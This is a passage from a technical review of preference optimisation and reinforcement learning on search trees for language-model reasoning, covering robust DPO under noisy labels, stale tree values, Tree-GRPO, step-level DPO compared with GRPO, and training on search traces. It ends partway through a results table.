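Smoothing with one fixed rate $\varepsilon$ for all pairs is called conservative DPO. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, show that it gives a biased estimate of the loss on clean labels. They subtract the loss for the opposite label instead of adding it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}}=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(w,l)-\varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(l,w)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

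$\mathcal{L}(w,l)$ is the DPO loss for the label as given, and $\mathcal{L}(l,w)$ is the loss with the label reversed. If each label is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, independently of the others, the errors cancel on average, so the expected loss equals the DPO loss on correct labels.

The difference appears once the policy has learned a general preference. Suppose 20% of labels are wrong, $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, and the policy gives the better step an $h$ of 2. The table shows how strongly each pair pushes the policy towards its labelled preference and the average push towards the better step.

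| Loss | Correctly labelled pair | Reversed pair | Average push towards the better step |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.12 | 0.88 | −0.08 |
| Conservative DPO | −0.08 | 0.68 | −0.20 |
| Robust DPO | 0.45 | 1.21 | +0.12 |

Under plain DPO, the reversed pairs outweigh the correct ones and pull the policy back. Conservative DPO pulls it back further, which limits overconfidence but also weakens correct preferences. Robust DPO has the same average gradient as plain DPO would on clean labels.

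The method's weights are larger, so individual errors have more effect and it needs more data. Chowdhury and colleagues' theoretical error bound grows with $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the share of wrong labels, and shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs. Compared with having no wrong labels, keeping the bound constant requires 2.8 times as many pairs when 20% of labels are wrong and 25 times as many when 40% are.

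When a pair appears only once, its robust loss falls without limit as $h$ grows, because the subtracted term keeps increasing. So a flexible policy can keep lowering the loss by memorizing labels, including the wrong ones. The theory assumes a simpler policy, whose log-probabilities are essentially linear in a fixed set of features.

Chowdhury and colleagues report that robust DPO performed better than plain and conservative DPO on film-review sentiment and on dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness. Their analysis assumes that preference labels are flipped at a known rate, below one half and the same for every pair. In practice, they choose this rate by cross-validation. In a search tree, pairs with close values and few visits are mislabeled more often, so a single rate will be too high for some pairs and too low for others.

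Other losses vary the correction from pair to pair. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) adds a parameter that changes how much each pair counts, though the parameter may need tuning for each task. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) gives each pair its own flip probability. A pair has no effect when that probability is one half, and the loss reverses the label when it is higher. MCTS-DPO does much the same when the preferred step has fewer visits than the rejected one.

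Reversing a label is risky if the flip probability is a poor estimate. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), at most half of the pairs flagged as flipped really were, so the method gives suspected pairs less weight instead of reversing them. As the share of randomly flipped labels rose from 10% to 30%, plain DPO's win rate against DPO trained on clean labels fell from 45.9% to 34.5%, while the weighted method's rose from 53.4% to 55.1%. Correcting every flipped label would at best have matched clean-label DPO, for a win rate of about 50%, so some of the weighted method's advantage must have another cause.

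### Training on the clearer pairs first

AlphaLLM-CPL keeps every pair that passes the margin but changes the order of training. Wang and colleagues score each pair by

$$\text{priority}=\text{reward gap}+\lambda\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)},$$

after scaling both terms to between 0 and 1. The reward gap comes from a fixed scoring model, while the second term changes with the policy. Training takes the highest-priority pair from each question, then the second-highest from each, and so on.

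In tests on Mistral-7B and GSM8K, ordering by the reward gap alone worked better than ordering by the policy's preference alone. Accuracy was highest, at 57.3%, with $\lambda$ at 0.5, and fell back to about the level of the reward gap alone with $\lambda$ at 1. Wang and colleagues conclude that the reward gap should dominate because the value network gives more accurate supervision than the policy.

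Much of the benefit appeared in the second epoch, on the same pairs:

| Model and test | Random order: first epoch | Second epoch | Chosen order: first epoch | Second epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, GSM8K | 32.4 | 32.1 | 34.3 | 36.5 |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 54.8 | 53.6 | 55.8 | 57.3 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, MATH | 32.2 | 31.7 | 32.6 | 33.1 |

Accuracy fell on all three models with random order and rose with the chosen order. The fall fits the idea that the policy had begun to memorize particular labels. However, the learning rate for the ordered runs was 10 to 20 times lower in the second epoch, which also limits memorization. Wang and colleagues don't give separate rates for the random-order runs, and they report the best checkpoint of each run. The first-epoch gains of 0.4 to 1.9 points are the safer estimate of the effect of ordering.

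The paper presents the ordering as a curriculum from easy pairs to difficult ones, not as a defense against wrong labels. It could still help against them, because the policy would learn first from pairs with wide gaps, which are less often reversed by chance. But the doubtful pairs come later in the same epoch, and DPO gives the most weight to pairs that contradict what the policy has learned by then. Dropping the doubtful pairs would be a stronger defense. The policy's own preference is a poor guide to label quality because it is a sum over tokens, so it tends to favor pairs whose preferred side is shorter.

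### SVPO's regularizer

SVPO's regularizer hardly corrects a reversed pair, because its weight is too small. It ties the policy's $h$ to the gap predicted by the value head, so in principle the head could counteract a wrong label. But if the predicted gap changes from +0.3 to −0.3, so that it contradicts the label, the $h$ at which the regularizer balances the DPO loss falls only from about 4.7 to 4.6.

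The head's predictions lie between −1 and 1, so the gap between two steps can't exceed 2. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the policy can match a gap of 2 by changing the odds between the steps by a factor of $e^{20}$, or about 500 million, which Chen and colleagues point out is practically no limit.

The accuracy gain from the regularizer therefore probably has little to do with wrong labels. SVPO may get more protection from continuing ordinary supervised training on correct solutions during preference training, with a weight of 5 against 1 for the DPO loss. These solutions count as correct because their final answers are right, so a reversed step pair doesn't affect them, though some of their steps may still be wrong.

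### Training a scorer and leaving the policy alone

Wrong pairs can't change the policy's weights if a separate model learns from them. *Enhancing Decision-Making for LLM Agents via Step-Level Q-Value Models* (2025) trains such a model on step pairs from MCTS and uses it to choose among the actions an agent proposes. MASPRM does something similar for systems of several language models. If the separate model misjudges a step, it chooses the wrong candidate, but the policy doesn't become more likely to write the bad step elsewhere. Developers can also replace the separate model without retraining the policy.

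Using a scorer to choose among candidate steps shifts computation to the time of answering, because the policy must write several candidates at each step. In SVPO, the policy alone scored 59.5% on MATH, and using the value head to choose among five candidates raised this to 64.4%. Choosing the highest score also selects for overestimates, so errors in the scorer matter more as the number of candidates grows.

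*rStar-Math* (2025) argues that Q-values are too imprecise to use as exact scores, even after many rollouts, but can still separate good steps from bad ones. The method, which Microsoft developed to train small models on mathematics, therefore trains its scorer on pairs of steps, with the high-valued step ranked above the low-valued one.

Wrong value estimates still rank sibling steps correctly when the siblings share the same error, as when a weak completer halves both success rates, or when the gap between their values is wide compared with the noise. The ranking can be wrong when the values are close, because the noise in both adds up. It can also be wrong when the completer repairs the mistakes in one sibling more often than those in the other.

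Experiments don't show that rankings are better in general. Luo and colleagues trained one reward model on success rates and another on pairs, and the first classified 70.1% of steps correctly, compared with 64.2% for the second. The test somewhat favors the first model, because it measures how well a model classifies single steps as right or wrong, and training on pairs doesn't set a cutoff between the two.

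SVPO's value head also needed the Q-values to compare steps that follow different prefixes. Without the Q-values, its beam search with three partial solutions scored 56.7% instead of 67.2% on MATH, and 28.6% instead of 40.8% on OCWCourses.

### What happens to a shared bias

In the earlier case, the sound step succeeds 50% of the time, and its flawed sibling succeeds 60% of the time because the completer often repairs it. With eight rollouts each, 69% of the untied labels favor the flawed step. A margin of 0.25 raises this to 80%, because it removes a larger share of the labels that favor the sound step. Running more rollouts or fresh ones confirms that the flawed step succeeds more often. A longer search gives it more visits, so visit-count smoothing favors it too.

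Robust DPO makes this case worse. It treats the minority labels as errors, and with $\varepsilon$ at 0.2 it trains the policy as if 81% of the labels favored the flawed step. Reordering the pairs doesn't change any label, and SVPO's value head learns from the same values. A separate scorer would learn the same wrong preference, but training it wouldn't change the policy itself.

Question filtering can reduce this bias, but only by removing questions on which the completer always recovers. SCAN's rescaling doesn't change the order of siblings. Changing the label requires information that success rates don't contain, such as a judge's assessment of whether the rollouts repair an earlier mistake.

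Testing on new trees can't reveal bias in the labels if the same completer supplies them. Chen and colleagues used 10,633 new pairs to compare the policy with the value head, but these pairs would contain the same bias as the training set. A smaller set of human judgments would be more informative. If 30% of labels are wrong, having people judge 400 randomly chosen pairs would estimate that share to within about 4.5 percentage points, and sorting the errors by type would show whether they favor a particular kind of step.

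## Does the tree have to be rebuilt as the policy changes?

A Q-value estimates how often one policy succeeds after a step. Training on the pairs changes that policy, so the old values gradually become less accurate for the updated model. How much this matters depends on how far the policy moves. In the MCTS-DPO experiments, pairs from trees built only once, with the starting model, produced about nine tenths of the total gain on competition mathematics but only about two thirds on school science.

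### How pairs go stale

Suppose a policy can begin a problem by setting up an equation or by trying values. It finishes correctly 40% of the time after setting up an equation and 60% of the time after trying values, so the preference pair favors trying values. Training on other pairs then makes the policy better at algebra, and the rates rise to 80% and 65%. The label was correct when the search produced it but now favors the worse step. More rollouts during the search would have reduced reversals caused by chance, but would not have prevented this one.

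The trained policy also reaches different prefixes. If each step it writes has a 60% chance of being in the old tree, only 0.6⁴, or 13%, of its solutions are still in the tree after four steps. The preference pairs give no direct signal about the other 87%, including any mistakes that training has made more common. DPO can itself cause this shift by making both steps in a pair less likely.

Xie and colleagues show search trees for the same science question before and after training. The later tree had more branches that reached the right answer and longer chains of reasoning. On ARC-Challenge, the share of questions for which the search found a right answer rose from 83.0% to 92.1%. A rebuilt tree can therefore supply correct steps for questions that had none before, though it may also contain fewer wrong steps to contrast with them.

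### From one fixed dataset to trees grown during training

The simplest option is to build every tree with the starting policy and train on the resulting pairs. AlphaLLM-CPL also re-sorts the pairs with the updated policy before the second epoch, but the Q-values stay the same.

MCTS-DPO refreshes its data by searching a batch of questions with the current policy, training on the resulting pairs, and then searching the next batch with the updated policy. Training usually stopped after about 30% of the mathematics questions and half of the commonsense questions, so the method searched each question at most once. Refreshing the data this way requires no extra trees, but search and training must alternate, whereas the trees for a fixed dataset can all be built in parallel before training begins.

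At the other extreme, trees are built during reinforcement learning, and each update uses samples from a nearly current policy. *DeepSearch* (2025) does this with MCTS on problems with checkable answers. Each node holds 256 tokens and a solution can have up to 16,384, which allows about 64 steps. In tests of nodes from 128 to 1,024 tokens, longer nodes made the tree narrower and the search less likely to find a correct solution.

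*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) tests how often the data needs refreshing by varying $s$, the number of training steps between updates to the model that generates it. With $s = 1$ the data is always current, and with $s = \infty$ it all comes from the starting model. On mathematics problems, DPO did far worse with $s = \infty$ than with any finite $s$ tested, but finite values above 1 did about as well as $s = 1$. These runs used ordinary DPO without search trees. If the result carries over, rebuilding the tree occasionally would give most of the benefit of keeping it current. The interval can still be too long, since on tasks without checkable answers training became too unstable at $s = 100$.

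### Two theorems about fixed and fresh data

Xie and colleagues give a theoretical argument for refreshing. A question $x$ has one best response $y^*$ and $n$ worse ones. In each of $M$ rounds, a sampling policy draws two different responses, and a label marks one as preferred. $y^*$ wins every comparison it appears in. Training then brings the DPO loss to exactly zero on every pair.

Theorem 3.1 covers a fixed sampling policy. Suppose this policy gives some worse response $\bar y$ a probability of at most $\epsilon$ in either draw, while the policy in training gives it at least $c$ in some round. Then, with probability at least $1-2\epsilon M$, there is a policy with zero loss on all pairs for which

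$$\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)\le 1-c .$$

The proof relies on the fact that the DPO loss on a pair reaches zero when the dispreferred response has zero probability, regardless of the probabilities of other responses. If $\bar y$ never appears in a pair, nothing in the loss pushes its probability down. With $\epsilon$ at 0.001, $c$ at 0.4 and 50 rounds, there is at least a 90% chance that a policy can fit the data perfectly and still give the best response no more than 60% probability. The theorem proves only that such a policy exists, and training may not find it. The guarantee also weakens with more rounds and is vacuous at 500.

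Theorem 3.2 covers sampling from the latest policy. If $M>n+1$, every policy with zero loss on all pairs satisfies

$$\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)=1 .$$

Each round reduces the losing response's probability to zero, so the policy never draws it again. After $n$ rounds, all the worse responses have probability zero. This counting argument needs slightly fewer rounds than the theorem requires.

A real policy gives every response some probability, so it can't reach a loss of exactly zero. The proof includes a bound for small losses. If the loss on a pair is at most $\eta$, then

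$$\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\le \left(e^{\eta}-1\right)^{1/\beta}\,\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} .$$

With $\beta$ at 0.1 and a reference that gives both responses the same probability, a loss of 0.5 means the dispreferred response has a probability of at most 1.3%, and a loss of 0.1 lowers that limit to about two in ten billion. These limits apply to the loss without label smoothing. MCTS-DPO uses a smoothed loss, which never gets close to zero for most pairs. If the preferred step has 12 visits and its sibling has 4, the minimum loss is 0.56.

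The assumption of correct labels matters more when the data is fresh. If a single wrong label marks the best response, $y^*$, as dispreferred, the policy never samples it again. If $y^*$ appears in five comparisons and each label has a 10% chance of being wrong, there is only a 59% chance that all five labels are correct.

The theorems also assume a manageable number of possible responses and repeated rounds on the same question. But a language model can word a solution in an enormous number of ways, and MCTS-DPO searched each question at most once. MCTS-DPO's gains must come from applying what it learned on one question to others, which the theorems don't cover. Theorem 3.1 is still useful for its underlying idea, that a fixed dataset can't correct a mistake its sampling policy hardly ever makes.

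### What refreshing added in MCTS-DPO

The table compares step pairs from the starting policy's trees with step pairs from refreshed trees. Scores are percent accuracy, and the search used no reference solutions.

| Test | Before | Fixed pairs | Refreshed pairs | Share of the gain from fixed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 60.6 | 70.8 | 76.4 | 65% |
| AI2 Science, middle school | 70.9 | 82.6 | 88.2 | 68% |
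| CommonsenseQA | 54.1 | 68.5 | 74.8 | 70% |
| SciQ | 80.8 | 87.4 | 88.5 | 86% |
| GSM8K | 75.9 | 79.9 | 80.7 | 83% |
| MATH | 28.9 | 31.9 | 32.2 | 91% |

The difference on MATH is only 0.3 points, small enough to be chance. Xie and colleagues explain that fixed data can work well when the starting policy was already well trained on similar problems, as theirs was in mathematics. This fits the idea that tree values go stale as the policy changes. The policy improved by three points on MATH and by 16 on ARC-Challenge, so its old trees probably described it better on MATH.

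On ARC-Challenge, refreshing the data mattered more than choosing step pairs over whole-solution pairs. Refreshing raised the score with step pairs by 5.6 points. When both kinds of pair came from refreshed data, step pairs scored only 1.1 points higher than whole-solution pairs.

However, the two science and commonsense runs used different amounts of data. The fixed run used 19.2% of the 12,000 training questions (about 2,300), and the refreshed run used 47.8% (about 5,700). Xie and colleagues stopped training when performance leveled off. The fixed run may have stopped early because its pairs had gone stale, which would be a real disadvantage of fixed data. But the comparison can't separate the effect of fresh pairs from that of more questions.

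Refreshing didn't produce steady improvement either. Xie and colleagues attribute the repeated peaks and dips in validation accuracy on ARC-Challenge to too little training on each batch. Suppose response 1 is better than response 2, which is better than response 3. Training on responses 1 and 2 as a pair lowers the probability of response 2. If that probability stays high enough for the policy to sample response 2 again, training on a later pair of responses 2 and 3 raises it, and the cycle can repeat indefinitely.

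Their suggested remedy is to train for several passes on each batch before collecting new pairs. This comes from the proof, not from an experiment with different numbers of passes. Repeated passes also give the policy more chances to memorize wrong labels, which may have happened in AlphaLLM-CPL's second epoch on randomly ordered pairs. A dip could also come from a batch with unusually many reversed pairs, in which case more passes would make it worse.

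### When one model writes, judges and learns

In MCTS-DPO, the policy writes the candidate steps, rates its confidence in them and then trains on the result, so an error in its ratings can carry over into the next tree. Suppose the policy rates long explanations too highly. Long steps then get inflated Q-values and are preferred in more pairs, so training makes the policy write more of them in the next tree. Training may also strengthen the bias, because the same weights produce the confidence ratings.

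The answer check limits this loop. Without discounting, confidence can reverse a pair of sibling steps only if it is higher for the worse step by more than twice the gap between their success rates. This limit is the same in every round because the checker never changes.

But as the policy improves, more siblings tie on the final answer, so confidence determines the preferred step in more of the pairs. If two siblings have one rollout each and the same success rate $p$, their outcomes tie with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$. That is 50% when $p$ is 0.5 and 82% when $p$ is 0.9. The tied pairs matter little for accuracy on that question, since both steps usually succeed, but the policy can still learn a style of reasoning from them.

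Xie and colleagues found that the model's reasoning grew longer after training. They attribute this to step-level supervision, but a growing preference for long explanations in the self-evaluation could have had the same effect. They measured self-evaluation but did not track how its errors changed from one round to the next.

Replacing the judge with rollouts scored by a fixed answer checker removes this source of drift. The checker rejects a wrong answer however confident the policy becomes, but a policy that learns to make mistakes and then repair them will still score well.

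### The search that DeepSeek abandoned

Training a separate value model on the results of searches it guided can create a similar loop. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's technical report on its reasoning model, describes an unsuccessful attempt at this. The developers broke answers into smaller parts and searched over them with MCTS, guided by a value model they had already trained. They then trained both the policy and the value model on the question-answer pairs the search found, and repeated the process.

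The developers give two reasons for its failure. First, text generation has a far larger search space than chess. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the history of the project, notes that the developers limited how far the search could extend each node, and that this could leave the model stuck in local optima. Second, a value model that can judge small steps is hard to train, and its weaknesses directly affect the generated text because it guides every step of the search. AlphaGo became stronger as its value model improved, but the developers could not reproduce this cycle. They conclude that search with a pretrained value model can improve answers at inference, but that repeated self-improvement through search remains a significant challenge.

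DeepSeek's experience is evidence against relying on a learned value model over many rounds. It is much weaker evidence about MCTS-DPO, which runs rollouts to a final answer and trains on contrasts between sibling steps, whereas DeepSeek trained on the answers its search found. DeepSeek also gives no accuracy figures to show how far the attempt fell short. R1-Zero, the first successful version of the model, used GRPO with fixed rules to reward correct answers and the required format.

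### Tree-GRPO

Reinforcement learning can also use trees without a value model. In *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ji, Ma and colleagues (2025) train agents to answer questions using a search engine. Each node in their trees is one complete agent step, with a thought, an action and the result. They avoid MCTS because its rounds depend on one another, while the software that runs language models is most efficient when it generates many texts in parallel.

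Their method, Tree-GRPO, grows a tree in three stages.

1. The policy writes $M$ complete attempts at a question in parallel, and each becomes the trunk of a tree.
2. The method picks $N$ nodes at random in each tree, excluding final answers.
3. The policy continues from each of these nodes to a new final answer. The method can repeat the second and third stages $L$ times.

This gives $M(1+LN)$ attempts. A random node is halfway through an attempt on average, so the expected compute is that of $M(1+LN/2)$ full attempts. (The published formula omits the $M$ from the second term, but the budgets in the experiments include it.) With $M=2$, $N=2$ and $L=1$, the policy generates six attempts with the expected compute of four full ones.

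Each attempt receives a reward for its final answer. Its advantage is the sum of two comparisons, one with the other attempts in its tree and one with the attempts in all trees for the question:

$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}_{\text{tree}}}{\text{std}_{\text{tree}}}+\frac{R_i-\text{mean}_{\text{all}}}{\text{std}_{\text{all}}} .$$

Suppose the rewards are 1, 0 and 0 in the first tree and 1, 1 and 0 in the second. The right answer in the first tree gets 1.41 + 1 = 2.41, and each right answer in the second gets 0.71 + 1 = 1.71, so a right answer gets a higher value when most of the other branches in its tree failed.

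The within-tree advantages add up to zero, so if the three attempts in a tree share their first step and have the same length, their updates to that step cancel. The within-tree signal then affects only the steps after the attempts diverge. DPO on a pair of sibling steps likewise gives no signal on the steps they share. The comparison across all trees does affect shared steps. In the example, it lowers the probability of the first tree's shared step and raises that of the second's, because more attempts from the second tree succeeded.

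### How close this is to step-level DPO

Ji and colleagues prove a link between the within-tree comparison and step-level DPO. They assume that only two continuations are possible after each prefix, one with a reward of 1 and one with a reward of 0. Let $p$ be the probability that the policy writes the winning one. Both methods then have a gradient of the form

$$w\left(\nabla_\theta\log p_{\text{win}}-\nabla_\theta\log p_{\text{loss}}\right),$$

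and differ only in the weight $w$. In reinforcement learning on the expected reward, $w=p(1-p)$. In DPO with $\beta$ at 1 and without a reference model, $w=1-p$. The derivation for reinforcement learning leaves out the division by the standard deviation, which would change the weight to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$.

| Probability of the winning continuation | Step-level DPO | Expected reward | Expected reward, divided by standard deviation |
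|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.30 |

DPO and expected-reward training weight a pair similarly when the policy usually writes the preferred continuation, but the weights differ tenfold when it rarely does. DPO then gives the pair a large weight, while expected-reward training gives it a small one. The result concerns the direction of a single update, whereas the equivalence with advantage-weighted reinforcement learning that Setlur and colleagues proved concerns the final optimal policy. The result also doesn't imply that old pairs are as good as new ones, because Tree-GRPO samples its attempts from a policy that it keeps updating.

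### Results on multi-hop questions

Ji and colleagues compared Tree-GRPO with GRPO and GSPO on multi-hop questions, which require an agent to combine facts from several documents. GSPO is a variant of GRPO that corrects for outdated samples at the level of whole attempts instead of single tokens. The scores are the percentage of exactly matching answers, averaged over four test sets.

| Model | GRPO | GSPO | Tree-GRPO |
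|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 11.3 | 11.7 | 19.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 31.8 | 33.5 | 36.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 26.7 | 23.3 | 36.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.4 | 35.4 | 37.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 41.8 | 44.2 | 45.3 |

All methods had the same budget per question, about four full attempts measured in tokens and tool calls. The gain was large for models of up to three billion parameters, but only 1.4 points over GRPO for the 7B model. One of the four test sets, Bamboogle, has 125 questions but makes up a quarter of the average. For Qwen2.5-3B, eight more correct answers on Bamboogle account for 1.6 of the 5 points gained over GRPO.

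The trees helped most when samples were scarce. With a budget of two attempts per question, Qwen2.5-3B scored 14.9 with GRPO and 31.6 with Tree-GRPO. GRPO scored 33.9 with 16 attempts, still below Tree-GRPO's 36.8 with four.

Some of this advantage comes from having more attempts to learn from, and some from comparing branches. With a budget of four, using the trees but comparing each attempt only with the full set of attempts raised the average from 31.8 to 33.8. Also comparing attempts within each tree raised it to 36.8. Comparing them only within each tree made training collapse, because three attempts per tree were too few for a stable average. With seven attempts per tree, the within-tree comparison alone scored 34.6, against 31.4 for GRPO at the same budget.

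Where branches start also matters. When Ji and colleagues allowed branches at any token instead of between agent steps, the average fell to 22.2, well below GRPO. They suggest that branching in the middle of a thought wastes samples and assigns credit to fragments. Mathematical reasoning has no tool calls to mark where steps end, so these gains may not carry over to trees whose steps are sentences.

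### Refreshed step pairs against GRPO

*Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling* (Xiong, Payani and Fekri, 2026) provides a closer comparison between refreshed step pairs and online reinforcement learning. Its iterative Step-DPO runs for four rounds of about 3,000 questions each. In each round, the current policy writes solutions, and the method selects four steps from each solution and samples alternatives to them. It estimates each alternative's chance of reaching the right answer from eight rollouts, using twisted sequential Monte Carlo sampling to correct for differences between the rollout model and the policy. The method does not use MCTS, but the resulting pairs are sibling steps.

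A pair counts only if the logarithms of the two success rates differ by more than 0.4, which means the better step must succeed about 1.5 times as often as the other. This threshold is easy to pass by chance when success is rare. Suppose two equally good steps each succeed 10% of the time, and each rate is estimated by counting successes in eight rollouts. In 49% of comparisons, one step has no successes and the other has at least one. The method replaces a rate of zero with 0.001, so all of these comparisons produce a pair.

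For mathematics and logic questions other than the hardest competition problems, each new round refreshes the tree only partly. It brings new prefixes and candidate steps, but a separate 1.5-billion-parameter model writes the rollouts, so the values reflect the ability of a model that doesn't improve with the policy. Xiong and colleagues argue that the rollouts only have to rank the steps correctly. In a test, models of 1.5 and 8 billion parameters were about equally accurate at judging whether a prefix could still lead to a right answer, and the smaller was much faster.

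The reference model can also go stale. The published loss uses the policy from the start of each round as the reference, which limits how far the policy moves within a round but not over all four. The implementation notes name the original supervised model instead. The choice of reference can affect the result. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, response lengths collapsed during online DPO on checkable tasks when the reference model was not updated along with the policy.

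Xiong and colleagues trained the same supervised models with Step-DPO, GRPO, and DPO on whole solutions. The scores are average accuracies over MATH500, AIME24, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles.

| Model | Whole-solution DPO | Step-DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 42.0 | 47.8 | 48.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 53.4 | 60.3 | 59.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.6 | 59.1 | 60.0 |

Step-DPO beat whole-solution DPO by 5.8 to 7.5 points, a much larger margin than in most of the 2024 comparisons. Its scores ranged from 0.9 points below GRPO's to 0.4 above. The full system of Xiong and colleagues scored higher than all three, at 54.2, 66.2 and 66.1, but it adds a second policy that plans each step, so its lead doesn't measure the value of step pairs.

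All methods used the same questions, but not the same compute. Step-DPO needed 64 continuations per question: eight rollouts from each of two alternatives at each of four steps. GRPO sampled four solutions per question in each of four epochs, or 16 in total. These counts don't show which method used more compute, because GRPO's solutions were complete and came from the full-sized policy, while many of the Step-DPO rollouts started partway through and came from the small model. GRPO also had a limit of 4,096 tokens per response during training, half the limit for Step-DPO. A solution that needed more tokens could not earn a reward, which may have hurt GRPO's results on the hardest problems.

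## How does this compare with training on whole search traces?

Step pairs teach a policy which step to write next, but they contain no examples of what to do after a bad step. Search traces include such examples because they record the whole search, and a model trained on them learns to search while it writes its answer. Both kinds of training data can come from the same tree, but step pairs use its failed branches as steps to avoid, while search traces include them in the text the model learns to write.

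### Turning a tree into text

To turn a tree into a trace, a developer first chooses an order in which to visit its nodes. It can be the order the search followed or a shorter route picked afterwards. The text then gives the step at each node, each judgement ("not 16") and each return to an earlier prefix. Training is ordinary next-token prediction, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{trace}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\log\pi_\theta(z_t\mid x,z_{<t})\Big],$$

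where $x$ is the question, $z_t$ is a token of the trace and $z_{<t}$ is everything in the trace before it. There is no reference model and no preferred side.

Suppose the problem is to make 16 from the numbers 2, 3 and 5, using each once. A search goes through "5 × 2 = 10" twice and fails both times, then goes through "3 + 5 = 8" and succeeds. With rewards of 1 and −1, the two steps have Q-values of −1 and 1. This small tree can supply three kinds of training text:

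| Training data | Text |
|---|---|
| Search trace | Make 16 from 2, 3 and 5. Try 5 × 2 = 10, leaving 3 and 10. 10 + 3 = 13, not 16. Go back to 3 and 10. 10 × 3 = 30, not 16. Go back to 2, 3 and 5. Try 3 + 5 = 8, leaving 2 and 8. 8 × 2 = 16. Goal reached. |
| Best path | Make 16 from 2, 3 and 5. 3 + 5 = 8, leaving 2 and 8. 8 × 2 = 16. Goal reached. |
| Step pair | After "Make 16 from 2, 3 and 5", prefer "3 + 5 = 8, leaving 2 and 8" to "5 × 2 = 10, leaving 3 and 10". |

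Training on the pair makes "5 × 2 = 10" less likely as a first step, while training on the trace makes it more likely because the trace begins with that step. But the trace also gives the model an example of noticing the failure and returning to the original numbers.

### Traces against correct solutions

Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Stream of Search (SoS)*, tested training on search traces in Countdown, a larger version of the same game with four numbers and a target from 10 to 100. They wrote twelve search programs. Some used breadth-first search, which develops several partial solutions at once, and others used depth-first search, which follows one partial solution to its end before trying another. The programs chose steps using rules of thumb, such as how far the sum of the remaining numbers was from the target. They ran on 500,000 problems and solved about 57%.

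Each trace records the current numbers, the operations tried, the moves between nodes and the checks against the target. It omits the heuristic scores, so the model has to infer why the search went one way and not another. In one published trace, the search tries 31 operations before it completes a three-operation solution, so about 90% of the operations are not part of the solution.

Gandhi and colleagues trained two 250-million-parameter models for the same number of updates, one on search traces and the other on a correct solution to every problem. The trace model solved 51.27% of new problems and the other model solved 25.73%, even though 43% of the traces ended without a solution.

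However, the two models used different amounts of computation to answer. The trace model could fill 4,096 tokens with attempts, while the other model wrote one short solution. The result is good evidence that a model can learn to search in its own text, but it doesn't show whether searching is the best use of those tokens.

The trace model solved slightly fewer problems than the search programs did on average. Its task was harder because it had to do the arithmetic and keep track of the remaining numbers itself. It made about two arithmetic errors per trace.

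### Improving on the original searches

A model trained to imitate a clumsy search will also search clumsily, so Gandhi and colleagues trained theirs further on its own results. In one version, they had the model generate 100,000 correct traces and then trained it on them. Three rounds of this raised accuracy by about five points. In another version, they used reinforcement learning with a reward for correct, short traces, which raised accuracy by about six points.

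The improved models solved about 36% of 10,000 training problems on which the original searches had failed, though another of the twelve programs might have solved some of those problems. The models also solved about 4% of 10,000 problems that none of the programs could solve, so they went slightly beyond the searches they had learned from.

Training only on a model's own successes adds nothing on problems the model never solves. *Guided Stream of Search* (Moon, Park and Song, 2024) addresses this limit by using known solutions. Moon and colleagues first gave a trace model the opening steps of the solution as a hint. With one correct step, the model finished 73% of the training problems, and with two it finished 92%. But longer hints made the resulting texts less probable under the model, and they worried that training on improbable text would damage its ability to search. The reference steps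 that MCTS-DPO sometimes adds to its trees raise a similar concern.

Their solution was to put each correct step inside a failed search. If a search has reached one correct step but missed the next, the method picks a child the search explored from that correct step and replaces it with the missing step. It then deletes the text after it and lets the model continue. The correct step follows some failed attempts, as it would in a real search, so the text is more natural for the model.

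After this training and reinforcement learning with PPO (proximal policy optimization), the model solved 74.8% of new problems with familiar targets. PPO without the guided stage reached 65.1%, or 66.0% with an added reward for each correct intermediate step. Showing the model the steps in context therefore worked much better than rewarding it for finding them.

In *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training*, Moon, Park and Song applied a later version of the method to Llama-3.2-1B. With one attempt per problem, the guided model solved 62.7% of problems, and a model trained only on its own successes solved 62.3%. With 32 attempts, the guided model solved 96.8% at least once, compared with 76.6% for the other model. The guidance mostly widened the range of solutions the model could find. On CodeContests, a set of programming problems where each step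 is a whole attempt at the program, a seven-billion-parameter model improved from 4.5% to 9.4% without guidance and to 10.5% with it.

### Learning to go back without learning the mistake

Next-token prediction on a trace trains the model to make the mistakes as well as to recover from them. In *Step Back to Leap Forward* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), each backtracking example contains a correct partial solution, a wrong next step and a special token that means "go back". The loss covers the partial solution and the token but skips the wrong step, so the model practices recognizing a mistake without being trained to make it.

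The method, called self-backtracking, also needs a search program to carry out the backtracking when the model answers. The program samples $N$ continuations and keeps as candidates those without the special token, which the model uses to signal when to go back. It takes $\sqrt N$ of the others back one step, samples again from there, and repeats this up to $b$ times. It then returns the candidate with the highest average token probability under the model.

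Yang and colleagues built 500,000 Countdown examples, half of them correct solutions and half backtracking examples on the same problems. This let them treat the data as preference pairs and run DPO as a baseline. The scores are the percentages of problems with familiar targets that were solved.

| Training and method of answering | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
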